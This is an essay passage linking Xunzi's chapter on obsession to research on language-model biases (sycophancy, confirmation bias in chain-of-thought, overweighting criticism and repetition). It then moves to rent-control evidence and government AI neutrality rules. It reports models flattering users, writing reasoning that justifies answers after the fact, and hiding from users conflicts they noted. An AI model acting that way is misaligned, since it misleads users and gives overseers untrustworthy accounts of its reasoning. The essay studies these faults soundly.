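### Desire and sycophancy

Like the Jixia scholars, who wrote to win the favour of rulers, models are prone to *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with the user's stated view against the evidence. Researchers trace it partly to the stage of training in which people choose between two answers, because people often prefer the one that agrees with them. This training rewards answers that win approval, so it affects a model's answers much as desire affects a courtier's, whether or not the model wants approval.

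Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on medical questions. Each model first chose between two answers. The researchers then suggested the other options one at a time, and the model could keep its answer or switch. On questions modelled on the American medical licensing exam, final accuracy was on average 16.4 percentage points lower than when the models saw all the options together.

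Models did even worse when they had to withhold judgement. In another version of the test, the researchers removed the right answer, so a model should have kept saying "none of the above" to every suggestion. Models did so 32.4 points less often than when all the options appeared together. Strong models had this problem too. On difficult published cases, GPT-5.2 lost 2.3 points when defending a correct answer but 29.5 when defending a refusal to choose. In a follow-up that included both right and wrong suggestions, models that gave up "none of the above" accepted both kinds at nearly the same rate.

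As soon as someone proposed an answer, these models often broke Xunzi's rule against deciding while in doubt. Sycophancy may not fully explain this, since the suggestions came without pressure, and Laban and colleagues found that models did worse over several messages even when nobody suggested anything wrong.

### Polishing a corner

The thinkers Xunzi criticises take the corner they see to be sufficient and then embellish it. A model would have a comparable fault if it produced reasons for an answer it had already settled on. Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) estimated a model's initial leaning from the probabilities it gave when it answered directly, without these steps. They found that this leaning skewed the steps the model wrote and affected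 how it used them to reach its final answer.

In Naphade's experiments, asking for step-by-step reasoning about the documents shifted the probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point on average. Naphade concludes that the reasoning mostly justified answers after the fact. But the model was asked to reason only after it had given a first answer, so the reasoning may have served to defend that answer. *Ask WhAI* (2025) describes a similar effect in models playing doctors. When the researchers asked a model for a diagnosis and then asked it to justify belief in one particular diagnosis, its language moved from caution towards belief.

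*DERELAB* (2026) tested models on conclusions that hold until an exception turns up, such as that a bird can fly until one learns that it is a penguin. When new information went against their earlier conclusions, models showed confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Letting Qwen3-32B think at length before answering suppressed the bias. The longer reasoning may have helped because it came before the model committed to an answer. It did not help in the experiments of Laban and colleagues, where two reasoning models deteriorated about as much as the other models. The reasoning models' replies were a third longer, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

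### Settling doubt by doubt

The fool in "Jiebi" uses doubt to settle doubt. A model does something similar when it treats its own uncertain answer as evidence that the answer is right. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then gave the model advice, supposedly from another model of known accuracy, and asked for a final choice. In some trials, they replaced the model's first answer with "xx" so that the model couldn't see it when making the final choice.

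Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence, although the answer gave it no new information. On an easy question about even numbers, it usually rejected a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted for its own, so it was not simply copying. When they said that the visible answer came from a different model, the bias towards that answer disappeared. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less when their first answers were visible.

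*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) notes that models acting as judges favour answers that are longer, more confident or closer to their own. This matters for companies that use models to grade model answers, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their tests for political bias. Giving the judge the correct answer does not remove the problem, since, as *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) points out, the judge still has to reconcile that answer with what it learned in training.

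Asking a model to explain its own judgement is of limited help. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its decision most, then removed the documents one by one to check. The model had named the right document for 26 per cent of questions. Random guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time, so the model's reports carried some information but were unreliable. Pronin found that people also do badly when they look inside themselves for signs of bias.

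### Faults that Xunzi does not predict

Xunzi's scholar is afraid to hear his learning criticized, but models often give in to criticism too easily. Kumaran and colleagues compared the changes in Gemma's confidence with those that the rules of probability would justify, given the adviser's stated accuracy. Opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, and agreeing advice about 1.1 times. They see this as different from ordinary sycophancy, which would exaggerate the effect of agreeing advice as well, though they suggest that training on human preferences may have contributed. The same model can therefore hold too firmly to an answer it can see and still give too much weight to advice that contradicts it.

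Models also treat repetition as evidence when they shouldn't. Naphade gave models either up to ten different documents that opposed their first answer or rewordings of a single opposing document. Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its answer in 63.7 per cent of cases with the different documents and in 75.6 per cent with the rewordings. The other three models showed the same pattern. Someone could exploit this by filling the web with paraphrases of one claim.

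An obsessed person in "Jiebi" also errs in a consistent direction, whereas models are often erratic. When Laban and colleagues gave models a task piece by piece over a conversation, good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points on average. This spread accounted for most of the loss in performance, since the best runs were only 16 per cent worse than when models received the whole task at once.

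Models can also go wrong in what they leave out of a reply. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* reports that Gemini and two downloadable models marked a conflict between a document and their stored knowledge much more often in their reasoning than in their answers to users. Xunzi thinks misguided people miss what their obsession hides from them, but in these cases the models had noted the conflict and did not tell the user.

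### Tests of remedies

Starting again is the remedy most like Xunzi's emptiness. Laban and colleagues tried several ways of presenting the same information to two models on four of their tasks. A recap, as they use the term, repeats everything the user has said so far.

| Model | Whole task at once | Pieces in a single list | One piece per message | Recap at the end | Recap in every message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
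| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

A single complete message worked nearly as well as the original task. Recaps recovered only part of the loss, probably because the model's earlier attempts were still in the conversation. Handa and Azad had better results with recaps, which fully restored performance for document-search systems that first pick out names and keywords from the question.

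A fresh start can also expose another error. Hiding Gemma's first answer removed its overconfidence when the advice was neutral, but made the model far less confident than it should have been when the advice opposed that answer. With the answer visible, the two errors had roughly cancelled out. Someone who opens a new conversation to get an unprejudiced second opinion should therefore avoid mentioning that another adviser disagreed.

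*Temperature* controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, and setting it to zero was one of the fixes that failed. It made models much steadier when they received the whole task at once, but when they received it piece by piece in conversation, good and bad runs still differed by around 30 points or more. Steadiness would also not be enough for Xunzi's stillness, which concerns fancies that disturb understanding, because a steady model could reliably repeat its first mistake.

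The counterpart of Xunzi's unity is keeping two sources in view without letting either spoil the other. When Naphade began with one document on each side of a question, models needed more evidence before they changed their answers, and repetition had less effect, although only Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave more weight to different documents than to rewordings. As a remedy, Naphade recommends deliberately searching for dissenting views. Like honest advisers, such a search can supply objections that a model would not produce if asked to think of the opposing case itself.

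*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) criticizes fixed rules for settling conflicts between memory and documents. A system that always follows the document fails when the document is wrong, and one that always follows memory gains nothing when the document is right. The paper proposes merging the two according to a number for how far to trust the document. On one test, settings between 0.1 and 0.5 gave about the same total score. The method helps when the model knows something and the document is unreliable, but not when the model knows nothing about the subject. Of these remedies, it is the most like Xunzi's scale, although someone still has to choose how far to trust the document.

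Using a separate judge is promising, because Gemma's tendency to stick with its first answer disappeared when the answer was attributed to another model. This is good evidence that a grader should not be told when an answer is its own. But a second model may still miss what the first one missed, since the two may have been trained on much of the same text.

Debate between models faces the same difficulty. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* blames confirmation bias on a lack of independence among the hypotheses a model considers, and proposes a way to get a more varied debate from a single model. The results on repetition suggest that if several copies of a model make the same argument in different words, the judge may mistake this for independent agreement. Debate is more likely to help when the debaters draw on different documents.

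### Can a model be empty, unified and still?

Some readers will think that a model has these qualities if it behaves in the right way. Xunzi defines each quality as one part of the mind's activity not interfering with another, and experiments can detect such interference. Fraser's reading supports this view, because if knowledge is a skill, consistently good performance shows that someone has it.

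Xunzi's definition of emptiness, not letting stored knowledge harm new knowledge, is not enough by itself to test a model. A gullible model that follows any document it receives would pass. Xunzi did not need to rule this out, because he assumed a mind that keeps its learning and refuses what it thinks wrong. A fair test would include both reliable and unreliable documents, and check that the model learns from the reliable ones without letting the unreliable ones override what it knows.

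Other readers will say that the qualities belong only to someone who has cultivated them. The passage about Ji, the man in the cave, supports this. Xunzi says there that the benevolent person thinks with reverence and the sage with joy, and he calls this the way to govern the heart-mind. He is describing stages in a person's life. A model that answers well only in a fresh conversation is rather like Ji, who could think only where no mosquito would disturb him. Xunzi also says that the heart-mind gives orders and takes none, whereas a model works from instructions from its makers and users.

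Training complicates this objection because it permanently changes a model's habits, somewhat as study and ritual change a student's, and can reduce how much the order of evidence affects the model. But Xunzi's student eventually approves of what he has learned and holds himself to it, and none of these experiments shows a model doing that. Murray-Rust and colleagues add that models lack the conditions of accountability that would make them true speakers, even though people treat them as if they were speaking.

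Murray-Rust and colleagues also discuss a more ambitious claim by Neuman, who argues that language models represent many social identities without living as any of them, and so have a moral standpoint that no individual person could have. This sounds a little like Xunzi's description of someone who sits in a room and sees the four seas. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that a model still has a particular standpoint. They are right, but a model could still be empty in Xunzi's sense, because his empty mind also has a history and keeps everything it has stored.

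The behavioural standard is enough for deciding whether to rely on a model, provided it includes consistency. Consistency is much of what cultivation was supposed to produce. Xunzi wanted a ruler who could judge well among noisy petitioners every day, and a good average does not guarantee that. Gemma-4-31B's average performance barely fell when it received questions in pieces, but the variation between its runs nearly doubled.

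## One contested question, and who sets the weights

A city council that debates rent control hears from tenants, landlords, builders and economists, and most of them are right about something. Xunzi never wrote about rents, so his steps apply to the question only by analogy. Rent control is a suitable example because researchers have studied it since the 1960s and people who know the research still disagree.

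Rent control is a legal limit on what landlords may charge. Older laws fixed the rent itself. Newer ones usually limit how fast it may rise, often only until the tenant leaves, and many exempt new buildings.

### What happened in San Francisco

San Francisco began to control rents in 1979 but exempted small buildings because it assumed their owners were not big businesses. Bigger businesses then bought many of these buildings, and in November 1994 voters narrowly approved a ballot measure to end the exemption. The change covered only buildings from 1979 or earlier, so a house with three flats built in 1978 came under control but a similar one built in 1982 did not.

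Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, used this accident to compare the two groups. They traced people's addresses through records such as phone books, voter files and magazine subscriptions. Five to ten years after the vote, 18 per cent of the tenants in uncontrolled buildings still lived at their 1994 address. In controlled buildings the share was 3.5 percentage points higher, an increase of about a fifth. They found that most of the people who stayed because of the law would otherwise have left the city. The effect was stronger for older households and people who had already lived in their flats for some years.

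Landlords responded to lower rents by taking flats off the rental market. Controlled buildings were 8 percentage points more likely to become condominiums or something similar, and the number of renters living in them fell by about 15 per cent of its 1994 level. The housing that replaced the rented flats attracted people with incomes at least 18 per cent higher. In a brief on the working-paper version, Diamond and colleagues estimated that the loss of flats raised rents across the city by 5.1 per cent and cost tenants $2.9 billion. Future residents bore 42 per cent of this cost. People who already lived in San Francisco in 1994 seem to have gained overall.

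The comparison between buildings is convincing, since nobody who built a house in 1978 could have known that its construction date would matter in 1994. The citywide figure is less certain because nobody can observe San Francisco without the 1994 law, so the estimate depends on economic theory about how a smaller supply affects rents. Landlords could also escape control by selling their flats. A city that banned such sales might lose fewer rented homes, though its landlords might then spend less on repairs.

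### What other cities add

In *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research*, Kholodilin (2024) reviewed the studies he could find from 1967 onwards. He then counted the results for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London.

| Effect on | Studies | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Rents in controlled homes | 65 | Lower in 56 |
| Rents in uncontrolled homes | 17 | Higher in 14 |
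| Supply of housing | 16 | Smaller in 12 |
| New construction | 16 | Less in 11 |
| Housing quality | 20 | Worse in 15 |
| How often people move | 26 | Less often in 25 |

A count like this gives a careless study the same weight as a careful one, and it mixes very different laws. It is also easy to overstate. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research body, wrote in a 2026 explainer that every study in the review found a smaller supply of rented homes. Kholodilin counted 12 of 16, or 9 of 10 published studies. That evidence is strong but not unanimous, and the evidence on new construction is weaker. *Rent Control and the Affordability of Rental Housing in Canada*, from the Canadian government's housing agency (CMHC), found no clear effect, possibly because so many laws exempt new buildings.

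Supporters of rent control say it need not reduce supply. *How tax reform would make rent controls feasible to deliver*, from the British anti-poverty charity JRF, argues that the outcome depends on whether landlords earn more than they need to stay in business. If they do, a cap can take some of the excess without driving them out. *Rebalancing the market* (Garcia and Macfarlane, 2026) also concludes that well-designed controls are viable. IFS objects that estimates of landlords' profits may miss costs such as the owners' own time, and that high profits should attract new landlords until rents fall. The IFS argument is stronger so far, though IFS acknowledges that there is no evidence yet from Britain.

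### Five corners

Xunzi's next step is to ask what each party sees and what its concern keeps it from seeing.

| Corner | What it sees | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability | Tenants under control pay less | Other tenants often pay more |
| Supply | A city needs homes to let, and landlords leave when returns fall | A family facing eviction this month cannot wait for new building |
| Stability | People build their lives around a home, with friends, work and schools nearby | Some tenants stay in flats that no longer suit them |
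| Property | Owners bought the buildings and have to maintain them | Part of a rising rent comes from a neighbourhood's success, which the owner did not create |
| Fairness to newcomers | People who arrive later need homes as much as residents do | A resident loses something she already has |

Comparing all five shows that supporters and opponents of rent control both appeal to affordability. Supporters are thinking of people who have a flat, and opponents of people who are looking for one. According to the CMHC report, in December 2024 the average two-bedroom flat on the market in Toronto, which has rent control, cost $2,798 a month, while existing tenants paid $2,111. In Calgary, which has none, the two figures were only $40 apart. But asking rents in Calgary had risen by 43 per cent in three years, and no law would have protected a sitting tenant whose landlord raised the rent to match.

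The five corners also leave out alternatives to a rent cap. Diamond and colleagues suggest that government could insure tenants against rent increases instead of making landlords do it, and the IFS would rather help poor tenants through taxes and benefits. An adviser who weighed the five corners perfectly, but only to decide for or against a cap, would not consider either option.

### Weighing, and stopping

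Kholodilin proposes his own scale, under which a city should adopt rent control only if its total benefits exceed its total costs. Mozi would have approved, but Xunzi would have asked what the sum leaves out. An analyst can price a lost flat fairly easily, but to price thirty years among the same neighbours she has to decide how much they matter, and her judgement then looks like a finding. If she adds up dollars without adjusting for income, she also makes a moral choice, to count a dollar to a rich landlord the same as a dollar to a poor tenant. Kholodilin says that whether some effects, such as higher home ownership, are good or bad is a matter of political values.

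The village drinking ceremony, with its ranking that leaves nobody out, suggests how Xunzi might weigh the same facts. Applied to housing, it would put elderly people in long-established homes first, then people looking for a home, and would allow landlords enough income to maintain their buildings. Xunzi would stop there because he thought the sage kings had settled how people should stand to one another. A modern adviser could stop for a humbler reason, that another study of San Francisco would be unlikely to change the advice. The result might read like this:

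> Rent control helps people who already have a flat, especially older tenants who have lived there for years, but makes it harder for others to find one. Each side tends to think of only one of these groups. Elderly tenants come first because they have the most to lose and the least time to start again. But newcomers need somewhere to live, and landlords need enough income to maintain their buildings. The city should therefore limit yearly rent increases for elderly tenants in long-standing homes, stop landlords from selling those flats while the tenants live there, and leave other rents alone.

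Equal treatment requires two answers. One user asks for the case in favour and the other for the case against:

> Rent control lets people stay near their work, their friends and their children's schools. In San Francisco, tenants in controlled buildings were about a fifth more likely to be at the same address years later.

> Rent control leads owners to stop letting their properties. In San Francisco, the number of renters living in controlled buildings fell by about 15 per cent.

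A full-range answer might run as follows:

> Supporters think nobody should lose a home because a neighbourhood has become fashionable. Many economists reply that controls reduce the number of homes to let. Some people believe owners should be free to set their own prices, and others believe nobody should profit from housing. Still others would help poor tenants with public money. Your answer will depend on which of these concerns matters most to you.

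Weighing on the merits might produce this:

> There is good evidence that rent control helps covered tenants stay in their homes and that it reduces the supply of rented housing. The claim that it makes a whole city affordable is weak. Protecting people from sudden rent increases is a strong reason to act, but on present evidence benefits or public insurance are better than a broad cap, because they could provide much of that protection with less harm to people still looking for a home.

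Under equal treatment, each user gets accurate facts but sees only one corner of the question. The full-range answer shows everybody all the main positions, but a reader cannot tell from it which factual claims are well supported. She can tell from the answer on the merits, which also avoids choosing between sitting tenants and newcomers by proposing a policy that helps both. If the city has no money for benefits, that answer gives her no further help. The answer built on Xunzi's steps can still rank the two groups, but she will accept the ranking only if she agrees that age and long residence give people a stronger claim, and a young family living in one room may not agree.

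All the answers could rest on the same studies. Those studies narrow the dispute a good deal, since nobody who accepts them can recommend a broad cap as a cheap way to house newcomers or say that it helps no one. But they don't settle how much a council should care about people who have not arrived yet, and whether San Francisco's law looks like a gain or a loss depends partly on that. IFS likewise calls it a political choice whether the redistribution is worth its costs.

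### The developer's weights

A developer sets some of the weights through training, whether it means to or not. Xunzi's praise of openness would support the decision of Anthropic and OpenAI to publish their rules. On rent control, those rules would have a model describe the evidence and leave the user to rank people's claims.

The published rules do not show everything that affects an answer. A user who reads that a model aims for balance still cannot see which considerations it tends to mention first, and CITP's study of ChatGPT suggests that a lean can come from emphasis alone. A company also wants customers on every side of a question, which gives it a reason to be fair to all of them but can also make a vague answer look fair. Xunzi would at least want the rules to require a model to point out what the user's question leaves out, such as the people outside the city who will need a flat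 next year.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The American government has tried to set a standard for the language models its agencies buy. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market. It sets two principles for federal purchases. *Truth-seeking* requires accuracy, objectivity and acknowledgement of uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* forbids developers to build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers on purpose, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

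In December 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) issued detailed guidance in a memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their buying procedures. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* explains that agencies must put the principles into new contracts and may end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum does not bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, it is in force and due to expire on 11 December 2027. The Pentagon issued its own contract language in October 2026. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’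 AI* reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer.

Xunzi would like much of the truth-seeking principle, which resembles his rule about doubtful observations. A housing official who asks about rent control should hear about both the tenants who stayed in their homes and the flats lost from the rental market. The neutrality principle is harder to apply, because whether "tenants have a right to stay in their homes" or "owners have a right to set their own rents" counts as ideological dogma will depend on the official who reads the answer. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that officials could apply the Pentagon's broad wording unevenly. Xunzi made a similar objection to Shen Dao's reliance on law.

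The order also names one target, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it calls an existential threat to reliable AI. Its examples in the Federal Register include a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. Those were real errors, but aversion is on Xunzi's list of ten, and an official who has learned to look for one kind of slant may overlook another. Han Fei, who told rulers to hide their dislikes, would have predicted a further problem, since the order announces a dislike to every company that wants a contract. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) makes a similar point in its headline, that the order encourages technology companies to censor their chatbots.

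The record on openness is mixed. The standard is public, and Xunzi would have approved of the exception for judgements that a user can readily see. Vendors may also have to disclose the hidden instructions and filters that affect a model's answers, but only to the agency, and Xunzi wanted the ruler to be candid as well. Hickok (2026), a critic of the memorandum, adds in *Lawfare* that it lets vendors evaluate themselves.

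### Core socialist values

China's rules reach much further. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, effective 15 August. The measures apply to services that companies offer to the public in China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold the twelve "core socialist values" that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, which include prosperity, harmony, equality, justice and the rule of law. It prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that undermines national unity or social stability. Under the same article, providers must also prevent discrimination and make their answers more accurate and reliable.

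The measures resemble Xunzi's own politics more than the American order does. They assume that there is one right standard, that the state knows it, and that teachers of the public should conform to it. They also state their values openly instead of claiming to have none. But they do not rank their twelve values, so they do not yet provide a scale for weighing one against another. For example, equality might favour a cap on rents, while prosperity might favour more building.

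The prohibitions cause a worse problem, because a ban on unsettling content removes some considerations before the weighing starts. Suppose tenants in a Chinese city blame a local housing policy for their high rents. A provider that fears being charged with undermining social stability may train its model to avoid the complaint, even if it is true. Officials who use the same model to find out what tenants think will then not learn of it. Xunzi's warning to secretive rulers applies equally to a ruler who punishes what he does not want to hear. His chapter on obsession therefore gives better reasons against the prohibitions than his politics does, since his politics allowed censorship.

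### The user and the voters

Philosophical liberals would leave the weights to the user. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls explained why reasonable people can disagree even when they share all the evidence. They may agree about which considerations matter and still weigh them differently, partly because they have led different lives. On this view, the disagreement over rent control does not show that anyone is obsessed. A user also has to live with her decision, and nobody has authorised a company or a model to make it for her. If a model set the weights, all its users would share its mistakes, whereas the mistakes they made on their own would vary.

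A Confucian can reply that the user's parents, her friends and the news she reads have already shaped her weights by teaching her whom to worry about. Someone who has only ever known homeowners will weigh property heavily without having chosen to. A model that accepts these weights does nothing to broaden her view, whereas a loyal minister tells his king what he is missing even if the king has not asked. The Confucian can add that an adviser who withholds judgement still has influence, because a person can weigh only what others have shown her.

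This reply is a good argument for telling users what they have overlooked, including things they would rather not hear, but it does not justify choosing the ranking for them. To do that, the adviser would need evidence that his own ranking is right, and because of Xunzi's circle he has none that an opponent would accept. A model can therefore do much of what a loyal minister does, by telling a tenant about the newcomers and a landlord about the elderly tenant, and still let each of them decide what to think.

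Rent control also complicates the liberal position, because the user is deciding for other people as well as herself. A tenant who gives her own security the most weight is also asking newcomers to pay for it. When a rule binds other people, the usual liberal answer is to let the public decide. San Francisco did that in 1994, but future residents, who bore much of the cost, could not vote.

A wider electorate would include more of them. Campaigners in Massachusetts wanted a statewide vote on rent control in 2026. Boston 25 News' *Mass. Supreme Judicial Court blocks rent control question from November ballot* reports that the state's highest court blocked the question because the proposal exempted homes run by religious organisations, and the state constitution excludes religious matters from such petitions. The campaigners say they can easily fix this. The case shows that a public process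 has its own rules about what people may propose.

Even so, a vote is the best source of weights for a city's law, because the losers can argue their case again and win next time. But it is a poor source of weights for a model's answers, because a model that adopted the majority's ranking after each election would make the next majority more likely to agree with the last one. Before a vote on rents, a voter would do better with a model that told her what the studies found, who would gain and lose, and which of those people could not vote.
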